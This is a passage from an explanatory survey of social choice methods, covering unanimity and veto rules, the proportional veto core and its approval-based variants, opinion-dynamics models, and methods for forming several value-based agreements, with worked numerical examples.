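With these figures, the person should want a rule that requires eight people to agree. If the decisions were dangerous enough to double the harm of being overruled, the totals would be 80, 45, 34 and 30, and unanimity would be best.

The zero in the last row covers only harm from what the group does. *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, accepts that a failure to act together can also leave people worse off than they need to be. If bargaining took no time or effort, the supporters of a worthwhile project could pay its opponents enough to accept it, so it would never fail. Payment works less well when people object on principle. A resident who thinks wind turbines desecrate the landscape may refuse any payment, and under unanimity that refusal blocks the project.

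### Why unanimous juries can make more mistakes

Requiring unanimity does not always prevent bad decisions. In a criminal trial, the rule lets one doubtful juror stop a conviction, which seems to protect the innocent, but Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) show in *Convicting the Innocent* that this protection can fail even when every juror wants the right verdict.

When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. Suppose one juror's own evidence points to innocence and the others vote according to their evidence. The juror's vote then matters only when everyone else has seen signs of guilt, which together outweigh that juror's own evidence, so the juror has a reason to vote to convict. If all jurors think this way, they may convict someone whom several of them privately believed innocent.

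Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, both kinds of error are equally bad, and each juror's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. In the model's equilibrium, where no juror can do better by voting differently, a jury of three that must be unanimous to convict will convict 14 per cent of innocent defendants. A jury of nine under the same rule convicts 20 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 48 per cent of guilty ones. Under majority rule, the share of innocent defendants convicted falls from 22 per cent with three jurors to 10 per cent with nine.

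The jurors in this model vote once, without talking to one another. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) instead lets jurors communicate or lets a split jury end in a mistrial. Under fairly general conditions, jurors then have no reason to vote against their own evidence, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, which used groups of three and six, many participants voted to convict against their own evidence, as the original model predicts, but the groups' verdicts fitted the model less well.

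### Majority rule with a veto

Under unanimity, members can't express a doubt without blocking the proposal. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, recommend letting members choose between yes, no and veto. A proposal passes if nobody vetoes it and enough members vote yes. They prove that, if members coordinate on the better of two possible equilibria, nobody does worse under this rule than under unanimity, whatever their interests or evidence.

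The United Nations Security Council uses a similar rule. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. As Bouton and colleagues recount, the Charter's wording treats a permanent member's abstention as a veto, but the Council has long let permanent members abstain without blocking a resolution. In December 1973 it adopted Resolution 344 with all five abstaining.

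The same economists tested the rule in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016). Students in groups of nine guessed whether a computer had picked a red jar or a blue one. Each saw one ball from the jar and voted without discussion. All nine earned more if the group guessed right. Red was the default, so under unanimity the group chose blue only if all nine voted for it.

In one setting, 70 per cent of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. In the other, the blue jar held 99 blue balls and one red, and the red jar held 70 blue and 30 red, so a single red ball was stronger evidence than eight blue ones. The table gives the percentage of wrong guesses in the second half of the experiment.

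| Rule | Both colours equally informative | One red ball decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3 | 10.0 |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| Majority | 12.3 | 29.3 |

When the colours were equally informative, unanimity led to three times as many mistakes as majority rule with a veto. Students who saw a red ball blocked blue 47 per cent of the time under unanimity, but when they could vote no without blocking it, only 2 per cent of their votes were vetoes. When one red ball was decisive, simple majority did much worse than the other two rules, whose results did not differ significantly. Nearly all the extra mistakes under unanimity were failures to choose blue. Groups hardly ever chose blue when most of their balls were red, so the experiment did not show the feared rise in wrongful convictions.

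These students had a common aim and lacked only information. In the group of ten from earlier sections, six people rate option A at 9 and four rate it at 1, and everyone rates the compromise C at 6. Its members already know how they feel about each option, so the four would veto A even if they could vote no without vetoing, and the result would be the same under either rule. Any one of the six could also veto C. Bouton and colleagues conjecture that a group could require several vetoes to stop a proposal. The group would then need to decide how many to require, and how much a coalition of that size may block.

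### Moulin's proportional veto core

Dennis Mueller proposed an early rule of this kind, called voting by veto, in 1978. Each member makes a proposal, and the options are these proposals plus the status quo. Members then take turns striking out the option they like least. The one option left is nobody's worst. But the result can depend on who goes first, and the method needs exactly one more option than there are members.

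In 1981 Hervé Moulin extended the idea to coalitions of any size and any number of options. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, explain the rule and give a fast way to apply it. A coalition blocks an option if:

share of all options that every member of the coalition ranks above it > 1 − the coalition's share of the group

The options that no coalition can block make up the proportional veto core. In Ianovski and Kondratev's example, 60 people rank three options in the order a, b, c, and 40 rank them b, c, a. A majority would choose a, but the 40 can block it because they all rank two of the three options above a, and that share of the options (0.67) exceeds the share of people outside their group (0.6). Everyone prefers b to c, so the whole group blocks c, and only b remains. Ianovski and Kondratev don't claim that b is always the right choice. If b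 were elected president, 60 per cent of the public would have preferred a, and b might struggle to govern. If the options were meeting times, choosing a could leave the hall half empty.

Moulin proved that at least one option always remains unblocked. A rule that treats members alike can't guarantee coalitions more blocking power without sometimes blocking every option. Suppose any two people in a group of ten could block one of five options, so that a fifth of the group could block a fifth of the options. If the group split into five pairs, each with a different least favourite, the pairs would block all five. A coalition's share of the group must therefore exceed the share of options it blocks, not merely equal it.

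### Ten people and five options

Suppose the ten people add two options, D and E, to the original three. The table shows the scores on the two values and the resulting ratings. The last column shows how many people rate the option 5 or more.

| Option | Scores | Each of the six | Each of the four | Ratings of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 0, 10 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
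| D | 8, 1 | 7.3 | 1.7 | 6 |
| E | 7, 3 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 6 |

The four rank the options B, C, E, D, A. They can block A because they place four of the five options above it, and that share, 0.8, exceeds the threshold of 0.6. They cannot block D because they place only three options above it, a share of exactly 0.6. If one of the six came to share their ranking, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and the five of them could block both A and D.

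The six can block options too. They rank the options A, D, E, C, B, so they prefer 0.8 of the options to B and 0.6 to C. Both shares exceed 0.4, so they can block B and C. The core therefore contains D and E. It leaves out C, which everyone rates at 6, and keeps D, which the four rate at 1.7. The rankings show that the six prefer three options to C, but not that they find C acceptable.

When several options survive, the group still has to choose one. Ianovski and Kondratev suggest veto by consumption. Every option starts at the same size, and all members eat away at their least favourite remaining option at the same speed. The last option to disappear wins. In this group, D and E disappear at the same moment, so they tie. The method is still useful because the core can be large. With random rankings and many voters, about half the options survive on average.

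Some groups need an order of priority instead of a single winner. For these groups, *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) gives a coalition less blocking power at each lower place on the list. The four could keep A out of the first three places, but not out of fourth. The paper also defines a stronger version, because a coalition that can keep any one disliked option from ranking too high may still see several disliked options near the top.

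### Which options can a group consent to?

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) combines rankings with information about what people find acceptable. Each member rates every option, sets a threshold, and approves of the options that reach it. The group then consents to any number of options, from none to all, and someone later chooses among the ones it consented to. In the example, suppose everyone's threshold is 5.

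Dong and colleagues give three reasons for a group to withhold consent from an option:

- *Too little support.* The simplest rule accepts every option that a fixed share of members approve of, such as half.
- *Harm to a minority.* A united minority should be able to exclude the options it likes least, even if most people approve of them.
- *A clearly better option.* If everyone approves of some options, the group should not consent to any that some members disapprove of.

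Their rule for protecting minorities is the Disapproval Veto Core. It adds a second condition to Moulin's, so a coalition can block an option only if:

1. the share of all options that every member of the coalition ranks above it exceeds 1 minus the coalition's share of the group, and
2. no member of the coalition approves of it.

The six can still block B, but they can't block C, because they approve of it. The four can block A. The group therefore consents to C, D and E.

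Under Dong and colleagues' rule, the group can name the coalition responsible for each option it excludes. They prove that any rule with this feature must exclude at least as much as theirs if it meets four further conditions. First, a united minority facing a united majority must be able to exclude its share of the options. Second, whether a coalition can block an option must depend only on what its own members report. Third, a block must still hold if a member comes to rank more options above the blocked one. Fourth, it must still hold if a member comes to approve of more of the other options.

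The rule can also be described as giving each of the ten people the right to block slightly less than a tenth of the list. Each of the five options is a fifth of the list, so the four people together, with slightly less than two fifths, can block one option but not two.

### Giving more power to larger minorities

The Disapproval Veto Core doesn't require a minimum level of support, so a group may consent to an option that nobody approves of. Doubling everyone's budget would ensure that at least half the group approves of every accepted option, but it would also double the power of even the smallest coalition. Dong and colleagues prefer the Approval-Weighted Veto Core. It keeps the second condition and replaces the first with:

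coalition size ÷ number of members who approve of the option > 1 − share of options that every member of the coalition ranks above it

If nobody approves of an option, the group excludes it. In the example, the four can now block D and E as well as A, because 4/6 (about 0.67) exceeds both 0.4 (for D) and 0.6 (for E). The group consents only to C.

The next table shows how much of the list a united coalition in a group of ten can exclude, whatever the others report. The coalition can exclude any share below the figure given.

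| Coalition size | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 43% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In a group of ten, the approval-weighted rule gives one or two people almost proportional power to exclude options, but it lets four people exclude nearly two thirds of the list. For large minorities, the rule is much closer to doubled budgets than to proportional power, although Dong and colleagues present it as a compromise between proportional power and majority support.

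The approval-weighted rule does avoid an odd feature of the Disapproval Veto Core, in which an extra objector can stop an option from being blocked. In a group of four choosing among five options, one person can block the option they rank last, because they prefer 0.8 of the options to it and the other three people make up only 0.75 of the group. Suppose a fifth person joins who also disapproves of that option but ranks another one lower. The first person can no longer block it alone, because the other four people now make up 0.8 of the group. The two objectors can't block it together either, because they both prefer only three options to it, which is 0.6 of the options, and the other three people also make up 0.6 of the group. Under the approval-weighted rule, a new objector can't have this effect, because the number of people who approve of the option stays the same.

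Neither veto rule addresses the third reason for withholding consent, so Dong and colleagues add a round of pairwise comparisons among the surviving options. In each pair, a member who approves of only one option supports it, and a member who approves of neither supports the one they prefer. The group keeps only the options that beat or tie with every other survivor, directly or through a chain of comparisons. If some options have everyone's approval, only those remain.

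### Results on five datasets

Dong and colleagues applied these rules to 600 simulated elections and four datasets from real people. In one dataset, CoVal, people ranked AI-written answers to ethical prompts and could flag any as unacceptable. The others came from election surveys, a survey about priorities for kidney transplants, and the Moral Machine, which asks people how self-driving cars should act in dangerous situations. The table shows how often simple majority approval accepted an option that the Disapproval Veto Core lets a minority block, and how often the core accepted an option that less than half the group approved.

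| Data | Cases | Majority approval fails a minority | Disapproval Veto Core accepts an option without majority approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Election surveys | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney transplants | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In the simulated elections, majority approval failed a minority in 115 of 600 cases. A rule that accepts an option when its average rating exceeds the average threshold also failed a minority in 27 of the 60 kidney cases.

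The approval-weighted rule had no failures of either kind in any dataset. But the proofs guarantee that result, so it isn't independent evidence for the rule. The experiments are more useful for showing that the other rules often fail outside contrived examples.

Even those rates depend on how the researchers built the data. In the kidney survey, people reported how much weight they gave to eight features of patients. The researchers used these weights to rate 100 sampled patients and assumed that a person approved of any patient with a positive rating. They did not ask respondents which patients they would find acceptable, and a different cut-off would have changed the counts.

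In 175 of the 319 CoVal cases, at least one answer had everyone's approval, but majority approval and both veto rules usually accepted other answers too. Adding pairwise comparisons to the approval-weighted rule removed those other answers. In the kidney cases, the rule with comparisons left close to one patient out of 100, so it nearly made the final choice instead of setting limits for it.

### Scattered minorities and approval ballots

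All these vetoes depend on agreement within the coalition. Suppose the four still disapprove of A but rank it second last, with two of them putting D last and the other two putting E last. The only options that all four prefer to A are B and C. Since 0.4 does not exceed 0.6, they can no longer block A under the Disapproval Veto Core. The approval-weighted rule would still let them block it, but not if they agreed on only one option above A.

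Someone with an unusual objection has even less power. In a group of ten, one person can't block any of five options under the Disapproval Veto Core, and could block one only if there were at least eleven. The rules also don't account for how much the objectors have at stake, which was central to Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection.

On an approval ballot, members mark the options they find acceptable instead of ranking them. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, show that it is a mistake to fill in the missing rankings arbitrarily and then apply Moulin's rule. Suppose there are four options, a, b, c and d, and one person approves of b and c, another of b and d, and a third of c and d. If each happens to rank option a in third place and the other unapproved option last, they block b, c and d between them, so the winner is option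 a, the only one that nobody approves of.

Halpern and colleagues instead define a person's flexibility as the share of options that person approves of. If a group of people is large enough and each member is flexible enough, at least one member should approve of the winner. The members don't need to approve of the same options, so this principle can protect people with scattered views.

If everyone approves of half the options and the approvals are evenly spread, half the people will disapprove of whichever option wins, so no rule can protect every coalition of that size. In general, if s is the members' flexibility, a rule can at best protect coalitions larger than 1 − s of the group. Ordinary approval voting, where the option with the most approvals wins, protects only coalitions larger than 1/(1 + s).

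When voters approve of four out of five options, the best possible rule protects any group of three voters out of ten, while approval voting protects only groups of six or more. Halpern and colleagues prove that one scoring rule achieves the best guarantee at every level of flexibility.

Simpler scoring rules serve flexible voters better than approval voting does, because they give more weight to ballots that approve of more options. This may encourage people to look for options they can live with, but it also lets someone add weight to a favourite by approving of options that have no chance of winning. People who can accept few options get the weakest guarantee. If each member of a coalition approves of only one option in five, the best rule protects the coalition only if it makes up more than 80 per cent of the group.

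### The list of options and false objections

The power to block a share of the options depends on what counts as an option. If the list contained only A, B and C, the four could block A, the six could block B, and the Disapproval Veto Core would leave only C. If D and E, which resemble A, are added, two options that the four dislike also survive. If the four then added five variants of B, they could block A, D and E, and the six could no longer block every version of B. Both sides therefore have a reason to add variants of the options they prefer.

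A group can reduce this problem by merging near-duplicates before voting. Where options vary continuously, such as ways of dividing a budget, Dong and colleagues measure a coalition's share of the options by volume instead of by counting them. Listing more versions of a budget then makes no difference, though someone still has to decide which budgets are possible.

The consent model also depends on honest reports. Ianovski and Kondratev show that members can manipulate Moulin's core, and approval thresholds give them another way to misreport. The six could overstate their thresholds and claim that C, which they rate at 6, is unacceptable. Under the Disapproval Veto Core they could then block it, leaving only D and E, both of which they prefer. The lie would be hard to detect because nobody else can observe a person's threshold.

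Under the approval-weighted rule, the same lie leaves no options, because the four can still block A, D and E. The outcome then depends on the default. If A is the current arrangement and stays in force until the group consents to something else, the six get their favourite option even though the four can block it.

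## Forming several agreements in place of one

A veto lets members block a decision, but it doesn't give them one they want. A group could instead divide so that people with similar values reach their own agreements. Liscio and colleagues proposed this for populations that cluster around several views, and Abia and colleagues suggest it for people who interpret a value in different ways. The group then needs a way to decide who belongs together. One approach builds on models of how people's opinions change as they listen to one another.

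### Averaging until everyone agrees

In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly average their opinions. Each member divides 100 points of trust among everyone in the group, including themselves. They then replace their opinion with an average of everyone's, weighted by those points, and repeat this until the opinions stop changing.

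Suppose Ana and David, two of the four friends, discuss the safety of travelling by private car, which Ana scores at 7 and David at 1. Ana gives 80 points of trust to her own opinion and 20 to David's, while David keeps 60 and gives Ana 40. Their scores are 5.8 and 3.4 after one round, 5.32 and 4.36 after two, and eventually both settle at 5. Ana has twice David's influence on the result because he trusts her twice as much as she trusts him.

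DeGroot proved that everyone reaches the same opinion if, after enough rounds, at least one member's original opinion has influenced all the others. This condition fails if, for example, the group consists of two factions that don't trust each other at all.

Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner argued in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981) that members should accept the result, because someone who trusts other people's opinions but refuses to average acts as if those opinions deserved no trust. This argument is persuasive for questions of fact. If Ana thinks David knows the accident statistics, she has a reason to lower her score. The argument is less persuasive for weights, because Ana can respect David without thinking she should care less about power just because he does.

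### Ignoring people who are too far away

Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002) studies what happens when people ignore opinions too different from their own. In each round, everyone moves to the plain average of the opinions within a fixed distance of theirs. The table shows the results when the friends start from their safety scores of 7, 3, 3 and 1.

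| Bound | Ana | Ben | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.42 |

With a bound of 4, Ana and David are too far apart to listen to each other at first, but both listen to Ben and Carla. After one round Ana's score is 4.33 and David's is 2.33, so they now listen to each other, and all four reach the same score.

Hegselmann and Krause also simulated 625 people with random opinions between 0 and 1. A bound of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, a bound of 0.15 produced two camps, and a bound of 0.25 produced a consensus. Their model describes how opinions might change in a society, not whether the resulting camps are fair or whether their members would accept them as agreements.

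### Merging value systems in separate groups

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use a similar idea to merge value systems. Their method has five steps:

1. *Utilities.* Each member has a utility function for the group's scores, which is highest when those scores match the member's own. It falls with the square of each gap, and falls faster on values to which the member gives more weight. A similar function covers the weights.
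2. *Confidence bounds.* Each member has one bound for scores and one for weights, which are meant to show how far that member is willing to move.
3. *Links.* Two members link if the distance between their scores, and the distance between their weights, are both below the smaller of their two bounds. Either member can therefore prevent a link by having a narrow bound. In the paper's case studies, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps.
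4. *Moves.* Every member moves part of the way towards the members they are linked to, and is also pulled back towards their own original value system.
5. *Repetition.* The members check their links again from their new positions and make another move.

For scores, the utility function is:

utility = − sum over all scores of [(group's score − own score) ÷ (1 − own weight on that value)]²

Each move follows this rule:

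new position = current position + ε × (sum of gaps to linked members) + α × (slope of own utility)

Here ε is a small fixed number, and α shrinks each round. If a move would put a score outside the scale or make the weights no longer sum to 1, the method uses the nearest permitted position.

Suppose the four friends all set a bound of 7 for scores and 0.5 for weights. Their weights are all within the bound, so only the scores determine who links. Across all six scores, Carla is 6.6 away from Ben and 4.7 away from David, so she links to both. Ben and David are 8.1 apart and don't link at first, but their links to Carla bring them together. These three friends, who prefer car sharing, form one agreement. Ana, who would drive, is at least 8.1 away from everyone, so she has a separate value system.

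If α shrinks at a suitable rate and the members of a group stay connected for long enough, they all end up with the value system that maximises the sum of their utilities.

The method is decentralised, so members exchange information with one another instead of sending it to a central computer. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say this can protect privacy. But in their experiments, every member could compare positions with every other member in every round, and each member's first position was their actual value system. Any gain in privacy would depend on limiting whom members can contact, which the paper leaves for future work.

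### Who has the most influence

The utility function gives a group's members unequal influence. A member's influence on a score is 1 ÷ (1 − weight)², where weight is the weight they give to that value. The table shows each friend's influence on the private car's safety score if all four are in one group.

| Friend | Safety score | Weight on safety | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 0.2 | 1.56 |
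| Ben | 3 | 0.6 | 6.25 |
| Carla | 3 | 0.3 | 2.04 |
| David | 1 | 0.4 | 2.78 |

Ben's score has four times the weight of Ana's because he cares more about safety. The group's score is the weighted average of the four scores, about 3.055, compared with an unweighted mean of 3.5.

This has the advantage of keeping some of the connection between weights and scores that separate averaging loses. In the earlier example, two people each gave a weight of 0.9 to a different value and both preferred option A, but the averages favoured B. With these pulls, the group would score A at about 7.9 on both values and B at 5, so A would win.

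But the pulls can also overcorrect. If both people scored A at 4.9 on their main value and 8 on the other, each would prefer A to B by 5.21 to 5. But the group would score A at only 4.94 on both values and choose B.

People can also gain influence by overstating how much they care about a value. A weight of 0.5 gives a pull of 4, a weight of 0.9 gives 100, and a weight of 0.99 gives 10,000. If all four friends report honestly and merge both their scores and their weights in this way, car sharing beats the private car by 4.47 to 3.39. If Ana instead claims weights of 0.1 for power, 0.1 for tradition and 0.8 for safety, her pull on safety rises from 1.56 to 25, and the private car wins by 4.80 to 3.12. She loses some influence over power and tradition, but her gain on safety more than makes up for it.

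Confidence bounds limit this kind of manipulation, because a member who claims extreme weights may be too far from the others to link with them. With a weight bound of 0.5, Ana's false weights would rule out a link to Carla but not to Ben or David.

Even honest members can have far too much influence. In Lera-Leri and colleagues' European data for 34 countries, Georgia gives religiosity a weight of 0.94. If all 34 formed one group, Georgia would have about 35 per cent of the total pull on the group's weights. The group's weight on religiosity would be about 0.72, compared with a plain mean of 0.53.

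### Eight agreements on energy policy

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the 876 value systems from the consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân and on value systems for 36 European countries. In each test, they gave every member the same pair of bounds, set so that a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the distances between members fell within them.

| Share of distances within the bound | Groups in the energy data | Groups in the European data |
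|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 45 | 11 |
| Half | 8 | 2 |
| Three quarters | 3 | 1 |
| All | 1 | Not tested |

With the tightest bounds, one of the 45 energy groups was large, most were small, and many contained a single person. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer eight groups, which served people almost as well as 45 and were much easier to interpret. The average distance between two members of the same group was 0.84 for scores and 0.08 for weights, compared with 2.47 and 0.25 when everyone was in one group.

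The eight groups ranked the policy options very differently.

| Group | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Residents do it themselves | Large-scale generation |
| 2 | The market decides | Municipality and residents, tied |
| 3 | Energy supplier for the country | The other options except storage, tied |
| 4 | All except residents and the market, tied | Residents do it themselves |
| 5 | Municipality and residents, tied | The market decides |
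| 6 | Large-scale generation and storage, tied | Energy supplier for the country |
| 7 | The market decides | Municipality, storage and large-scale generation, tied |
| 8 | Energy supplier for the country | Residents do it themselves |

A single consensus would hide these differences. But the paper doesn't report how many people are in each of the eight groups, so the council couldn't tell whether a ranking represents hundreds of residents or one. Four of the groups put either the market or becoming an energy supplier first, yet these two options received the fewest points in the consultation. Either those groups are small, or their rankings don't match what their members chose. The scores could cause a mismatch because they record only whether a value is relevant to an option.

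Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the government could vary its policies across the municipality if the groups live in different areas. They also suggest using the groups to target marketing and electoral campaigns, which residents may not have expected when they answered a consultation about energy.

### Whether people were better off

The researchers used the utility functions described above to compare their results with the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. In the energy data, the median consensus (p = 1) gave some people very low utility. The midrange consensus (p = infinity) kept everyone's utility for the scores between −12.33 and −8, but most people did better under the new method. Tighter bounds moved more people towards the top of the range, and the improvement was clearer for weights than for scores. In the European data, even two agreements produced a much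 narrower range of utilities than a single consensus.

These gains partly result from how the methods were compared. The new method maximises the same utilities that the researchers used to judge it, while the older method minimises a different measure of distance. Having more groups also tends to bring people closer to their own group's agreement, even if the population has no natural divisions. If each of the 876 people formed a group of one, everyone would have the highest possible utility without having agreed with anyone else. The results are therefore better evidence that the method can find closely matched groups than that those groups correspond to real communities of opinion.

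### Two groups of European countries

With the middle bounds, the European countries formed two groups. The mostly eastern group, which also included Italy and Portugal, gave more weight to religiosity, while the mainly western group gave more weight to permissiveness. Both groups viewed divorce more favourably than parenthood by homosexual couples.

The paper also reports that the more religious group viewed both actions more favourably than the other group did. This would be surprising, and the country data suggest that the labels on the paper's two tables of scores are swapped. Here are the published scores beside averages from the 34 countries in the earlier study.

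| | Parenthood, religiosity | Parenthood, permissiveness | Divorce, religiosity | Divorce, permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the permissive group | −0.62 | −0.38 | −0.37 | 0.15 |
| Labelled as the religious group | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Average of 17 countries where most people call religion important | −0.51 | −0.36 | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Average of the other 17 countries | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

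The first row looks like the third, and the second looks like the fourth. Applying the method's own pulls to the 17 more religious countries makes the match even closer, with scores of −0.61, −0.36, −0.36 and 0.14. So the group that viewed both actions less favourably was almost certainly the religious one.

The same calculation shows how unequal influence can be within a group. Georgia has about half of the total influence on the religious group's religiosity scores, so the published score for divorce on religiosity is −0.37, while the plain average is −0.16. Dividing Europe in two gave the western countries an agreement closer to their own views, but it left the other religious countries with scores that largely reflect Georgia's.

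### Whether members can really refuse

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues present confidence bounds as a way for members to reject an agreement that is too far from their own values. In their case studies, however, members did not choose their own bounds. The researchers calculated one pair of bounds from the distances between value systems and applied it to everyone, regardless of how willing each resident was to compromise.

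The method may not respect the bounds even if members choose them. The paper defines the problem as finding agreements that lie within each member's bounds, measured from that member's own value system. But the linking rule compares members' current positions, so a member can move in small steps and end up well outside their bounds.

Suppose five people start at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some scale, and each has a bound of 1.2. In every round, each person moves to the average of all the positions within 1.2 of their own, including their own. The table shows how they move.

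| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.31 | 2 | 2.69 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first and last people end up 2 away from where they began, although they were supposed to refuse anything more than 1.2 away. In the full method, each person's utility also pulls them back towards their starting point, but this pull is too weak to keep the group apart if α is small.

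Something similar seems to have happened in the European data, where all the countries joined one agreement under the widest bounds tested. In the data for 34 countries, those bounds would let a country's weight on religiosity change by about 0.36. The method's formula gives an agreed weight of about 0.72, which is 0.50 away from Czechia's 0.22 and also out of bounds for Denmark, Estonia, Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands. The plain mean of 0.53 would be within bounds for all six, but Georgia, at 0.41 away, would then be outside its bounds.

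A group could avoid this by comparing each proposed agreement with members' original value systems. The five people could then form two agreements, one at 1 for the first three and one at 3.5 for the last two, and nobody would have to move more than 1.

Even then, a single bound on total distance can't protect the things a member refuses to give up. On the friends' scale, no score can change by more than 6, so a bound of 7 would let the group completely reverse Ana's view of the car's safety, as long as her other scores changed little. Someone who would compromise on everything except safety needs a separate limit for safety, like the minimum levels Sileno and Zurek describe.

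### Learning a society's value systems from choices

Another approach infers several value systems from people's choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) assume that a society shares one set of scores for how well each option serves each value, but contains groups that weight the values differently. People compare pairs of options instead of giving every option numerical scores. For each pair, they say which option they prefer overall and which better serves each value. The algorithm uses these comparisons to learn the shared scores, each group's weights, and which group each person belongs to.

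Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge the result by two measures:

- *Representativeness* is how often a group's value system correctly predicts its members' choices, averaged over everyone in the society.
- *Conciseness* is how often the two most similar value systems disagree about which option is better. If it is zero, at least two of the value systems always give the same answer, so one of them is unnecessary.

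More groups usually raise representativeness but lower conciseness. To balance the two, the researchers look for the number of groups that maximizes conciseness divided by (1 − representativeness).

The algorithm starts with provisional weights and assigns each person to the value system that best predicts their choices. It then adjusts each value system to fit the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps. Because this can get stuck on a poor solution, the algorithm also makes random changes, such as adding or removing a group, and keeps the best solutions it finds.

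The researchers tested it on a survey of 388 train travellers in Switzerland. Each traveller made nine choices between two routes, which differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that people cared about saving time, saving money and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains.

A single value system, based almost entirely on comfort, predicted 80.7 per cent of choices. Three value systems predicted 84.5 per cent.

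| Main value | Its weight | Average number of travellers | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.92 | 262 | 86.5% |
| Time | 0.70 | 88 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 0.89 | 38 | 81.6% |

The improvement is small, about one extra correct prediction for every three travellers. Some of it would probably occur even without real groups, because the algorithm can assign each person whichever of the three value systems best fits their nine choices. Information the algorithm didn't use gives better evidence that the groups are real. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group but only 9 per cent of the sample, and people on shopping trips made up 16 per cent of the cost group but 8 per cent of the sample. The cost group also had lower incomes and fewer cars.

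The importance of comfort is less certain. In 28 per cent of comparisons, one route had fewer changes but the other had more frequent trains, so the researchers let the algorithm determine which counted as more comfortable. They acknowledge that it may therefore have attributed to comfort some choices that people made for other reasons.

The measures also left the number of groups unclear. The combined measure was highest with two groups, but the researchers chose three because two predicted choices only slightly better than one. When they allowed more groups, the algorithm always used the maximum. Conciseness with three groups is 0.429 in the paper's table but 46.1 per cent in its text.

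*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) later extended the approach to sequences of decisions. The researchers tested it on two simulated societies, so they knew the true value systems. In one, 15 firefighters with five value systems weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The algorithm found four or five groups, and representativeness was 0.968. In the other, 28 drivers with 14 value systems balanced reaching a destination, safety and comfort. The algorithm found only four to six groups, but representativeness was still 0.908. An existing method that doesn't look for groups while learning scored 0.922 for the firefighters and 0.890 for the drivers. The approach can therefore work when people behave as it assumes, but real people may not share a set of scores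 or apply fixed weights.

Shared scores make the groups easy to compare, but the approach can't represent disagreement about the scores, such as the dispute over guns. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that the assumption of shared scores may fail in multicultural societies. Their method also has no confidence bounds. It assigns every person to the closest available value system, even if that person would reject it.

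### When a group is large enough for its own agreement

A group can often maintain only a few agreements, for example because each one needs its own budget or staff, so it has to decide who gets one. Xingyu Chen, Brandon Fain, Liang Lyu and Kamesh Munagala propose a standard in *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2019). If n people share k agreements, any n/k of them are entitled to an agreement of their own. The arrangement is proportionally fair if no set of at least n/k people could name another agreement that all of them would find closer to their views than any of the k.

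Suppose twelve residents can have three agreements, so any group of four is entitled to one. Each resident says how many points out of 100 nature should get in the city's plans. Five say 0, five say 10, one says 60 and one says 100.

| Agreements | Sum of squared distances | Proportionally fair? |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 60 and 100 | 250 | No |
| 0, 10 and 80 | 800 | Yes |

A common way to form groups is to minimise the sum of squared distances. This method would choose the first arrangement, which gives each of the two unusual residents their own agreement while the other ten share one. But the five people at 0 would all be closer to an agreement at 0, and there are enough of them to claim one. The second arrangement gives both large groups exactly what they want. The two unusual residents share an agreement at 80, since they are too few to claim another.

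A proportionally fair arrangement doesn't always exist, but Chen and colleagues give a method that comes close. It draws a circle around every possible agreement and expands all the circles at the same speed. When a circle contains n/k people who don't yet have an agreement, the method adopts the agreement at its centre and assigns those people to it. Circles around adopted agreements keep growing, and the method assigns anyone else they reach to those agreements. No group of at least n/k people can then find another agreement that would bring each of them more than 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times closer.

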